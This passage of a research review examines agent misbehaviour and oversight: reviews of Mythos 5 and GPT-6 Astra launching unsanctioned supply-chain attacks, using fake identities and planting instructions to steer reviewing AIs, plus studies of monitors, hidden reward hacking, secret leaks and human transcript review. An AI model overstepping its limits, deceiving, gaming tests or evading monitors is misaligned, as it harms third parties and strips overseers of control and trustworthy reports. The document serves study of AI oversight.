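Anthropic published its own review on the same day in October, based mainly on the nine Mythos 5 transcripts with unsanctioned actions. Anthropic studied the attack on the open-source project in depth and the other eight runs more briefly. XenoSpectrum reports that those eight runs included a fake payment page that distributed malware and an attempt to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. In five runs, Mythos 5 tried to embed instructions to steer an AI that it expected to review its code.

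Anthropic judged the case about as serious as the package registry attack. The model departed somewhat less from the task this time, because it had tried permitted methods first. But Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

Both reviews found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models showed much less of this behaviour. XenoSpectrum also reports that recognising harm early made a model less likely to attack, but that models almost never stopped an attack once they had begun it. This fits the momentum effect in Anthropic's September reruns. The two teams shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. METR is due to carry out an independent review.

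The two reviews disagree about why newer models behaved better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI thinks the newer models may simply have been better at recognising a test. Its evidence comes from a second experiment, in which eight models each faced 100 simulated security challenges with a stated target. Each run began with a summary of many failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

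| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
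| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A reviewer should interpret the attack rates in light of the reasons behind them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might have attacked an easier target. Opus 4.8 filled its context window in 153 of its 200 runs and might have attacked more often with a larger one.

Anthropic's newer models usually gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping, which, taken alone, supports Anthropic's explanation. But those models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that the challenge was a test of alignment, meaning whether they would behave as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that has recognised such a test has a reason to stay within scope, and to write that it is doing so, whatever it would do elsewhere.

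A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so comparing only the runs in which a newer model never mentions one would not settle the dispute. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, it said an alignment test in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the difference from 2% is large. On this evidence, the improvement could come from training, from recognition of the test, or from both, and only the newer models' record on real work could show how much of it holds outside tests.

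### When a model claims to be in a simulation

While a model may behave better when it recognises an alignment test, it may attack more freely when it thinks its targets are fake, so a simulated test may overstate the danger. A developer could therefore be tempted to discount any attack in which the model wrote that nothing was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against this and recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning calls its surroundings simulated. Mythos 5 insisted that real people were simulated despite evidence to the contrary, so such a claim can't show that a model would behave differently outside a simulation. They add that OpenAI found models that appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

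GPT-6 Astra is the hardest case for this advice. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models did. But in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated, and it was right, since another model was generating every response. If Astra attacked because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, it was neither mistaken about the target nor reckless towards anyone.

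Järviniemi and colleagues reply that the attacks were still outside the scope of Astra's instructions. This is a good argument that Astra disobeyed, since a limit on targets applies in an exercise whether or not the targets are real. It is weaker evidence that Astra would harm real people, and the researchers left Astra out of their main comparison of answers and actions because they could not be confident of the results.

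How much a reviewer should discount an attack depends on how accurate the model's claims about its surroundings are. Suppose a model called its surroundings fake in 89% of simulations and in fewer than 1% of equally difficult real tasks. Its claims would then be fairly reliable, and its attacks in simulations would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The 0.76% figure can't establish this for Astra, because it comes from OpenAI's internal use and not from security exercises, where real and staged systems look alike. Even a rate below 1% could amount to many sessions if a model is widely used.

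The advice is sound for Mythos 5, because in two separate incidents the model said real people were simulated, and in replays it kept attacking after it had the facts. For Astra, a reviewer should record the breach of scope as a failure but leave open whether the model would attack a real maintainer. Answering that would require transcripts of Astra working on difficult real tasks, with a separate record of which systems were real.

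## Experiments that vary what a monitor is shown

The same transcripts contain GPT-6 Astra's attacks and its remarks that nothing was real, so a monitor that reads both has to decide how far the remarks excuse the attacks. Researchers have studied this problem by giving monitors the actions alone, the written reasoning alone, or both. A monitor does much better if the model wrote about a bad motive or a harmful effect, but it can do much worse if the model wrote a convincing excuse.

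### The case for reading reasoning

The case for reading a model's reasoning goes back to a March 2025 study of reward hacking by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. Models training on coding tasks had learned shortcuts such as calling `exit(0)`, which ends a program and reports success. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the OpenAI team prompted GPT-4o to look for such hacks in the models' transcripts. A program can call `exit(0)` for good reasons, so the code doesn't always show whether the model meant to avoid the tests. The monitor doesn't have to guess if the model wrote in its reasoning that the tests would now never run.

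The study's full title, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, also refers to the main danger, that training could lead models to obscure what they are doing. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers followed it with *Monitoring Monitorability*, on how to measure whether a monitor can tell what a model is doing. Shan, Liu and colleagues note in *Interactive Monitoring* (2026) that the work in *Monitoring Monitorability* included asking the model follow-up questions to get information the monitor would otherwise lack.

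In sabotage tests, *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?* (2025) found that monitors caught 96–98% of attacks when shown only the agent's reasoning and 8–20% when shown only its actions. The advantage of seeing the reasoning disappeared for some models once they concealed it.

OpenAI now treats monitoring as a secondary protection. Its system card for Astra, which reports on the model's testing, calls the model's own alignment the main way to avoid harm in a large public release and says monitoring is mainly valuable for making misbehaviour more visible. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the card, argues that OpenAI is playing down how much harder its newer models have become to monitor. If that is right, a reviewer should find harmless-looking reasoning less reassuring in a new model than in an old one.

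### Missed cases and false alarms

A monitor can pass misbehaviour as harmless, or flag something harmless. Yang and colleagues measure both errors:

```
miss rate         =  bad examples passed as harmless  /  all bad examples
false alarm rate  =  harmless examples flagged        /  all harmless examples
```

One study tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 examples, pairing each bad response with a harmless response to the same task. Most monitors that missed fewer bad responses also raised more false alarms. A higher flag rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a monitor judges better, since flagging every response would also catch all the bad ones.

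Their examples are also clearer than most real incidents. They kept a case of a model gaming its task only if two experts agreed on it, because gaming is often hard to tell from incompetence. For biased answers, they kept only questions that a model answered correctly without a misleading cue and incorrectly with one, which is a form of the counterfactual test. A good score on these examples is weak evidence that a monitor could judge the refund edit.

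### Anthropic's monitors and the three intrusions

Anthropic ran several monitors over the transcripts of its first three intrusions to see which would have caught them. One was an offline monitor, a prompted copy of Opus 4.8 followed by a filter, which reads transcripts after the event. Anthropic built it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also to catch unusually reckless acts. Another was the classifier in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This classifier allows or blocks actions and isn't shown the agent's reasoning. Anthropic doesn't use it in security tests, so its results show what it would have done if it had been running.

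| Run | Offline monitor, with the reasoning | Auto-mode classifier, without it | What the model did after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. | Would have blocked 66% of actions | Often tried similar actions and met further blocks |
| Internal research model | Flagged the run, but only after the model had put the harm into words | Would have blocked 7% | Rarely continued the attack |
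| Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |

The two figures for the offline monitor on the Mythos 5 run give the cleanest comparison, because the only difference was whether the monitor could see the model's reasoning. With the reasoning in view, the monitor accepted the model's claim, reached through biased reasoning, that its surroundings were simulated, so publishing a malicious package appeared to be a permitted part of an exercise. Without the reasoning, the monitor saw an agent opening accounts on public services and uploading malware.

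The jump from 1% to 50% doesn't show how much better the monitor's judgement became, because without the reasoning it might have flagged any attack, including permitted ones. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block the use of Claude for hacking, illustrate the problem. When they scored only the actions, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the public internet. To interpret the 50%, a reviewer would need to know how often the same monitor flags harmless exercises when it can't see the reasoning.

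In the research model's run, the reasoning helped the monitor. The monitor did not flag the tool calls or their results, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the run if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. The model was scanning and breaking into machines, as its task required, and the commands did not show that the machines belonged to strangers. The auto-mode classifier had the same difficulty. Anthropic suggests that it blocked so little because the run looked unusually like a normal exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block.

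Both results make sense if a reviewer gives admissions more weight than excuses. An agent might write that its targets are simulated whether it believes this or only wants a reason to continue, so that claim should change a reviewer's view only a little. But an agent attacking practice machines would hardly ever write that it had broken into a real company, so that admission is strong evidence of harm. It is not evidence of a bad motive, and the research model stopped after writing it, which counts in the model's favour.

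### What the auto-mode classifier reads

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes, and Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these requests. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's other text so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call", for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removes tool results because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker planted to hijack the agent.

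Anthropic also found that adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The company suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. Showing the classifier only tool calls produced the fewest misses, but without the user's requests it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

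The finished system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as consent to overwrite the project's history. So a monitor can wrongly treat an action as authorised even when it can't read the agent's justification. People may do worse. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, while human reviewers caught 13.6%.

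Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake, hijacking by planted instructions, and a goal of its own. The right response in all four cases is to block the action, so a classifier that only has to block actions doesn't need to know the agent's intent. A reviewer who has to tell the four apart needs the parts of the transcript that the classifier lacks. If an agent tries to delete job "abc123", which the user never named, only the tool results can show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

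Auto mode would not have checked the refund edit, because it lets an agent change files inside the project folder and leaves the user to review those changes later. A monitor that did check would need only the programmer's ban and the write to the test file to detect that the agent had broken a rule. To judge whether the agent did so by mistake, it would also need the compaction summary, because the ban might no longer have been in the agent's prompt.

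A block also gives the agent new information, so what it does next is evidence about its intent. The classifier returns the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. An agent that had honestly misjudged its permission should then stop. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped its attack and only gathered more information, which fits the earlier finding that its conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission. Mythos 5 often tried again. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these reruns, but they are a good reason to record every blocked action, the reason for the block, and the steps that followed.

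### Reading the reasoning and still missing the act

Some monitors do badly even when they can read an agent's reasoning and nothing in it is designed to persuade them. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a monitor could tell that an agent was about to give away a secret. The agent held a secret, such as a software deployment token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret for up to 20 rounds. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models that played the first agent, refused throughout some runs and gave in during others.

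Raghav scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a call that leaks the secret above one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each comparison used calls from the same scenario and round, so a monitor could not raise its score by detecting that the agent was under pressure.

Two language models read the reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote just before each call, with the secret masked. Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions, scored 0.60. GPT-5-nano scored 0.36, which is worse than chance. Raghav also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, and it scored 0.93 over the same reasoning.

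Training on labelled examples of leaks accounts for most of the probe's advantage, so the gap doesn't mean that a monitor has to look inside the network. Raghav trained the probe on such examples, whereas Jev and GPT-5-nano were given none. A basic text classifier, which counts words and short phrases, scored 0.86 when trained on the conversations leading up to the same calls, compared with 0.91 for a probe on the activations at the end of those conversations.

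Jev's scores also show that a poor monitor can look good. When Jev was shown the conversation that preceded each call, it scored 0.86 across all calls but only 0.40 within the same scenario and round. It identified situations in which some agent might leak, but not when a particular agent would. A reviewer of the refund edit could make the same error by assuming that an agent under pressure to pass a test had cheated.

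Raghav also varied how much of the transcript the monitors saw, using Qwen3-32B without written reasoning. The monitors forecast whether the agent would leak the secret in the current round or the next. Jev scored 0.51 when it saw only the agent's actions and posted messages, 0.64 when it also saw the other agent's messages, and 0.66 when it saw everything. GPT-5-nano and a third monitor stayed close to chance however much they saw, so the extra context clearly helped only Jev.

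Even the probe can't establish intent. In further runs with Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged nearly every disclosure made right after the agent read the secret, including disclosures that the rules allowed. Raghav concludes that it mostly detects an upcoming disclosure rather than a rule violation. gpt-oss-20b leaked the secret while copying a whole block of settings into a shared file, which Raghav notes could have been carelessness.

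### Detecting misbehaviour and reducing it

Shan and colleagues let monitors question agents during a run but not block them. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary task, such as emailing meeting agendas, and a hidden side task, such as leaking an internal key. Agents completed the side task in 46.0% of runs when they expected oversight but nobody questioned them, and in 20.7% when a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.7 questioned them closely.

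Averaged over three monitors, questioning reduced completion by 12.7 percentage points when the monitor was shown only actions, 22.7 when it was shown only reasoning, and 24.0 when it was shown both. Showing the reasoning nearly doubled the effect, and adding the actions to it made little difference.

These figures measure changes in the agents' behaviour, not the accuracy of the monitors. An agent may give up its side task because somebody seems to be watching, even if the monitor doesn't know what the task is. Some of the effect depended on who appeared to be asking, since completion was about 9 to 13 points higher when the questions came from a supposed intern instead of an official monitor. But the content of the questions also mattered. Stock questions that ignored what the agent had done left completion at 44.4%. A monitor that can see the reasoning may simply ask better questions.

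The result therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding that removing the reasoning helped its offline monitor. Anthropic counted flags on a finished run, while Shan and colleagues counted completed side tasks in runs that the monitor had influenced. The reasoning also differed, since Shan and colleagues' agents knew they had a side task and could mention it, whereas Mythos 5 wrote that it was doing nothing wrong.

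They measured detection separately, by giving another model the transcript up to the monitor's first question and asking it how suspicious the agent seemed. Adding the question made these scores better at distinguishing agents with a side task from agents without one, perhaps partly because it pointed to the action the monitor had found odd. Adding the agent's answer, which was its own account of its conduct, brought no consistent further improvement.

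Close questioning by the Opus 4.7 monitor also lowered agents' scores by 8.8 points on tasks with no side task, although one of the two statistical tests did not rule out chance.

### How training affects the reasoning field

How much a reviewer can learn from written reasoning also depends on how the developer trained the model. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

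Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a better score. A model that loses points for writing about a shortcut can improve its score by not taking the shortcut, or by taking it without mentioning it. In this run the model mentioned shortcuts less and took them more. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

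As a rough illustration, suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and the number of hacks grew by 26%, as the telltale features did. It would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 hacks and 80 of the final 126. A reviewer who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would see a fall of about 10%, although the true number had risen by 26%.

Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut also becomes weaker evidence of an honest mistake. Suppose a reviewer thinks a suspicious edit is equally likely to be a mistake or a hack, and that an agent making an honest mistake would never describe its edit as a shortcut. If the reasoning contains no such description, then by Bayes' rule the probability of a mistake is 90% for the model at the start of Google's run and 73% for the model at the end. Because the transcript would be the same in both cases, the record needs to include the model version and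 whether training ever rewarded or penalised the contents of the reasoning.

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That policy removes one reason a model might leave things out, but models also differ in how well they can control their written reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist. A reviewer may have to reconsider an old verdict if a later test shows that a model's reasoning was less trustworthy than it seemed.

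### Judging the actions before reading the explanation

No single set of fields works for all of these runs. Removing the reasoning would have helped the offline monitor with Mythos 5 but would probably have made it miss the research model. It is better to keep every field and control the order in which the reviewer reads them.

| Step | What the reviewer reads | What the reviewer writes down before going on |
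|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request, the stated limits and the tool calls | Whether each serious action was within scope |
| 2 | The tool results, up to each of those actions | What the agent had the information to know |
| 3 | The agent's reasoning and messages | Whether the verdict has changed, and which passage changed it |

Tool results can contain planted instructions, which might affect a monitor as well as an agent, so they come after the tool calls. The reviewer still needs the results because a verdict on intent depends on what the agent knew.

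At the third step, the reviewer can take the case more seriously at once if the agent wrote that its target was real, but should look for support outside the agent's text, such as a list of the systems in the exercise, if it wrote that the target was simulated. In the Mythos 5 run, a monitor working in this order would have examined the tool results before the model's claim about them. It could still have accepted the claim, but it would have had to explain why its own reading of the results was wrong.

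The case for this order is an inference, because the experiments varied whether monitors had a field, not the order in which they read the fields. A monitor might record a sound first verdict and then drop it after reading a confident excuse. Researchers could test this on the public Mythos 5 transcript by giving one monitor the fields in both orders, and include a set of harmless exercises to measure false alarms.

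Using two monitors avoids that risk. One never sees the reasoning, the other sees everything, and a person examines any run on which they disagree. Anthropic considers the two kinds of monitoring complementary, since the first can catch a forbidden action whose motive the agent hid, and the second can catch a bad motive behind actions that look harmless. The monitors need different information. When Raghav required the probe and a text monitor reading the same input to agree before stopping an agent, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The monitor without the reasoning would probably have flagged the Mythos 5 run, and the monitor with the reasoning would probably have flagged the research model's run.

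## How well people read agent transcripts

Asking a person to settle disagreements between monitors only works if people can read transcripts reliably. Researchers usually test this by having two people label the same run separately and counting how often their labels match. These studies asked people to judge whether an agent had finished its task, or where and how it had gone wrong, but not what it intended. Their agreement is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a reviewer could judge the intent behind the refund edit.

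Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Two people who read the Mythos 5 prompt might both conclude that the model had no internet access, when it did.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Two readers can agree often just because one answer is much more common than the other. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. A simple program searched for signs that the agent had checked its work, and counted any repeat of an earlier calculation as a check. One of the researchers read some of the runs and judged whether the agent had actually verified anything. The two sets of labels covered 81 runs.

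| | Researcher: verified | Researcher: did not verify |
|---|---|---|
| Program: verified | 4 | 12 |
| Program: did not verify | 2 | 63 |

They agreed on 67 runs, or 82.7%. But the researcher answered "no" for 75 of the runs and the program for 65, so their answers would often have matched even if they had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
κ  =  (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)
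```

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives each answer. The chance that both would answer "yes" is 16/81 × 6/81, or 0.015, and the chance that both would answer "no" is 65/81 × 75/81, or 0.743. p_e is the sum of the two, 0.758, so kappa is (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

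### Readers agree about success more than about causes

Three other studies used larger groups of readers. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recruited nine graduate students to judge whether agents had completed tasks on Android phones. The students could watch a video of each run and step through its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had ten graduate students use a checklist of requirements for each task to judge agents that operate a desktop computer.

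*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 students the harder task of identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the step where the failure began. The students read failed runs by teams of cooperating agents, and the runs averaged 156 steps. Adeniji and colleagues also had two people label 40 randomly chosen calculator runs without seeing any other labels.

| Study | Question | Agreement between readers |
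|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 931 runs with two to four readers each | Did the agent complete the task? | 88.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, 30% of the runs by three agents | Did the agent complete the task? | 89.2% to 98.6%, kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Adeniji and colleagues, 40 runs | Was the final answer correct? | 100%, kappa 1.00 |
| Adeniji and colleagues, 40 runs | Did the agent genuinely verify its work? | 75%, kappa 0.29 |
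| Zhang and colleagues, 310 pairs of labels | Which agent was responsible? | 66.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 310 pairs of labels | At which step did the failure begin? | 40.3% exactly, 50.3% within five steps |

The raw percentages are hard to compare because the rate of chance agreement differs. In the phone study, successes and failures were almost equally common, so readers would have agreed about half the time by chance, and 88.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.77. On the desktop, readers agreed on 98.6% of runs by OpenCUA-72B and 97.7% of runs by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but kappa was slightly lower for OpenCUA (0.86 against 0.88). OpenCUA finished only about 5% of its tasks, so readers who nearly always answered "failed" would agree more often by chance.

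On Zhang and colleagues' questions, someone who always blamed the agent most often at fault in each type of task would match 40.3% of the final labels, but someone who picked a step at random from a run of 156 would almost never be right. The students were therefore much better than guessing at finding the step, though they still disagreed more often than not. The contrast with judging success remains after correcting for chance.

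Hu and colleagues' students also marked the step where each failure began, but their published agreement, a kappa of 0.88, covers only whether the agent completed its task. It is therefore not evidence that people can find the causes of failures.

### What readers disagree about

When Zhang and colleagues' students disagreed about the step, they were usually far apart. About half of the pairs were within five steps of each other, 38.1% were more than 20 steps apart, and only about 12% were in between. The students probably often blamed different errors, since disagreements about when a single error began should have produced mostly small gaps.

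Under the instructions, readers had to identify the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which nobody later repaired. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the plan and corrected a mistake in the food budget, but left the room price unchanged. The correct answer is the step where the first agent recorded the price, though a reader who noticed the failed check might blame the agent that did the checking. To find that step, the reader has to know that the listed prices were per night.

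Errors like this can stay hidden for a long time. In Hu and colleagues' desktop runs, perception or planning errors typically went unnoticed for 17 steps, and 60% were noticed only at the last step.

The verification question is closer to a question about intent. An agent that repeats a calculation may be checking the result or may be stuck in a loop, so the reader has to judge why it repeated the calculation. The two blind readers always agreed about whether the final answer was correct, but they agreed about verification on only 30 of 40 runs. With so few runs, the true kappa could be anywhere from about zero to 0.67, so the result is weak evidence of how often readers in general would disagree about purpose.

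Some of the disagreement comes from how readers apply definitions. In a related test, the same two people examined cases where the calculator had returned a wrong value. They agreed on which value the agent then used in 32 of 35 cases. They agreed in only 24 of 42 cases (a kappa of 0.17) on whether the agent had quietly replaced the wrong value, meaning that it neither reran the calculation nor mentioned an error. In eight of the 18 disagreements, the agent had rerun the calculation, which the definition excluded, but only one reader applied that rule. Better training could have prevented those eight disagreements. It would not have helped where the surrounding steps contained no text and the readers split or answered "unclear".

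### Comparing labels with the point where a run was lost

Agreement among readers can't show whether they have found the real cause of a failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by comparing readers' labels with a measurement. For each failed run by a coding agent, they rebuilt the environment as it had been at many points and restarted the agent from those points, about 331 times per run. The share of restarts that succeed estimates the agent's chance of success from that point, and the loss at a step is the drop in that chance. Researchers used the same kind of comparison to find where o3 turned towards cheating at tic-tac-toe.

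In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and settled on the wrong part of the code. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from just before the search and in none of 32 from just after it. A file search looks unremarkable in a transcript, and most of the decisive steps that Shen and colleagues found were equally ordinary. In 35 of 47 runs, the largest drop in the success rate came at or before the agent's first edit.

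A person with a background in software engineering then read 30 of the failed runs mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing which were which, and marked the first mistake in each. The reader marked a mistake in only one successful run, but found none in seven of the failures. Of the 23 labels on failed runs, two fell on the largest loss, three came before it and 18 came after it. In 10 of those 18 runs, the measured chance of success was already reliably below 15% at the point the reader marked. Four leading language models also did badly, and only 7 of their 162 labels fell on the largest loss.

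A fifth model worked from the same pages as the reader and chose the same answer in 15 of the 30 failed runs. Neither agreed as often with any of the other four models, but both usually chose a step after the largest loss. Readers with similar habits can make the same error, so a high kappa between them would not show that they were right.

This is one person's reading, and the measurement it is compared with is also imprecise. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop in the chance of success only 28% of the time. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half of the decline. A reader who must name one step in such a run has to choose somewhat arbitrarily, which may explain some of the disagreement among Zhang and colleagues' students.

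A late label is also less of a problem for a reviewer who is judging intent. Suppose an agent misreads a document at step 20, which makes its honest attempt fail, and at step 60 knowingly edits a test to hide the failure. The reviewer needs to judge the edit, even though the error that caused the failure came 40 steps earlier. But if the agent edited the test because of the misreading, the reviewer needs to see step 20 to know that the edit was a mistake. A reviewer who stops at the edit will miss this evidence in the agent's favour.

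The measurement can't replace the reader here because it only finds steps that make success less likely. If success means passing every test in the shop's folder, the refund agent's chance of success would have risen to nearly 100% when it broke the rule.

### Reading time and machine assistance

Reading a long run takes hours. In *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), four researchers labeled 1,243 failed runs by agents that answer questions by searching the web. The average run contained 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, or about 49,000 words at the usual ratio for English. At 250 words a minute, reading one run would take more than three hours, and reading all of them would take each researcher about half a working year if they split the runs evenly. Most of the text is search results and web pages. Reading only the agent's reasoning would take about 45 minutes per run, but the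 reader could not check that reasoning against what the agent had seen.

Liang and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model read each run first and suggest a few places where the decisive error might be, with a reason and a proposed label for each. The researchers checked these suggestions against the transcript and could move, relabel or discard them. This makes the job feasible, but a researcher who starts with a suggested answer may stop looking once it seems plausible. Only one researcher labelled each run, so agreement between researchers could not be measured. Even with two researchers per run, agreement might have shown only that both had accepted the same suggestion.

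Some evidence suggests that people lean on labels they can see. The researcher who reviewed runs for Adeniji and colleagues could see the program's answers, and for 67 of 90 runs confirmed all of them in a single step. All the comparisons of final answers came from these confirmations and showed 100% agreement. The blind readers also agreed with the program about every final answer, so the shortcut probably did no harm here. It would be riskier on a question such as verification, where the program often made mistakes.

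Zhang and colleagues gave their students less help. A model summarised each part of a run without suggesting which step had caused the failure, and the students had to support their labels with the original text. This better protects a reader's independence, but the summary can still influence the verdict through what it leaves out. If the summary of the travel-planning run had omitted the room price, a reader might never have opened that step.

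Hiding a model's verdicts from human reviewers makes it possible to see where they disagree with it. In *Beyond Final Answers*, Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026) had a model judge 225 runs by agents doing industrial maintenance work, then had people review them without seeing its verdicts. Both the people and the model looked for hallucinations, defined as statements or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's role did not support. The people found at least one in 68.3% of runs and the model in 79.1%. The people and the model agreed on about 79% of runs (kappa 0.456). If the people had started from the model's verdicts, they might have accepted some of the extra hallucinations it reported.

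### Why an error label doesn't settle intent

Some error labels suggest intent even though their definitions don't require it. Hu and colleagues' students classified 9.1% of failures as "Fabricate Data", which sounds like lying but covers any specific fact or record that the agent reported without evidence in the run. The label would apply to an agent that invented a customer's charges to finish sooner, and also to one that believed it had already looked them up. Two readers could therefore agree on the label every time without knowing which had happened.

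Researchers may also drop the distinctions that matter most for judging intent. Liang and colleagues began with a detailed list of causes, but found in a pilot that the labels overlapped, so they settled on six broader categories. One of these, "Constraint Neglect", covers both agents that ignore a known contradiction between their answer and the question and agents that explain it away. Combining them makes sense for people repairing search agents, since in both cases the agent should have rejected the answer. But to a reviewer judging intent, ignoring a known problem looks like recklessness, while explaining it away looks like biased reasoning.

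It is also unclear how well people interpret an agent's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested model judges with and without the reasoning and found at most a modest gain in accuracy, about 1.6 percentage points for one model. But they gave the reasoning to every human reader, and the other studies didn't vary what people saw either. These studies therefore can't show whether a confident claim that "this is only a simulation" would sway a person as it swayed Anthropic's offline monitor.

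With the refund edit, two readers would probably find the important step at once, because the log contains only one write to a test file. They would be more likely to disagree about what the agent knew when it made the change, so the 40.3% agreement on long failed runs doesn't predict how well they would judge that. To measure it, researchers would need to arrange the cause of each run themselves. They could remove a rule from some agents' prompts, reward others for passing tests by any means, and instruct a third group to sabotage the work secretly. If the resulting transcripts contained similar edits, researchers could compare each reader's verdict with the known cause and with other readers' verdicts.

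### What would help a reader

None of these studies compared people with and without a particular aid. The case for the following aids is based on where readers struggled and on the rules researchers adopted to help them.

A reader should see the task and its limits first. In Badave and colleagues' runs, the most common hallucinations were procedural, such as skipping a required step or falsely claiming to have completed one. They point out that a reader can't spot these without knowing the prescribed procedure. A reader also needs to know each agent's role to notice that the wrong agent made a decision. For the refund edit, the page should open with the programmer's request and the exact wording of the ban, followed by a note of when the ban was in the agent's prompt. Without that note, a reader could wrongly assume that the agent still had the ban at 16:47.

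Every claim in a verdict should also link to the step that supports it. Hu and colleagues required their students to cite steps for their labels, and excluded any claim in the agent's final message that no action, tool result or screenshot supported. Adeniji and colleagues built a viewer that shows each automatic label beside the relevant steps and keeps the original label when a person overrides it. With such links, somebody can check a verdict that "the agent knew about the ban" in minutes instead of reading for three hours. If two readers disagree, the links also show whether they relied on different passages or interpreted the same one differently.

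Readers should record their own view before they see a model's suggestions about where to look, at least in serious cases. This may be impractical when a run takes hours to read, and a factual summary that doesn't propose a cause is then a reasonable compromise.

A verdict form also needs to let reviewers record doubt about where and why a run went wrong. Liang and colleagues let their researchers mark a range of steps when neighbouring decisions were equally good candidates for where the run went wrong, and the average range covered about four messages. The researchers could also decline to label a run, and they discarded 431 of the 1,674 runs that an automatic check had marked as failures, or about a quarter. They did so because the agent's answer was acceptable after all, the question was faulty, the record was incomplete, the decisive evidence had never entered the record, or several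 errors mattered equally. Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200 runs, some of them because experts could not resolve the ambiguity.

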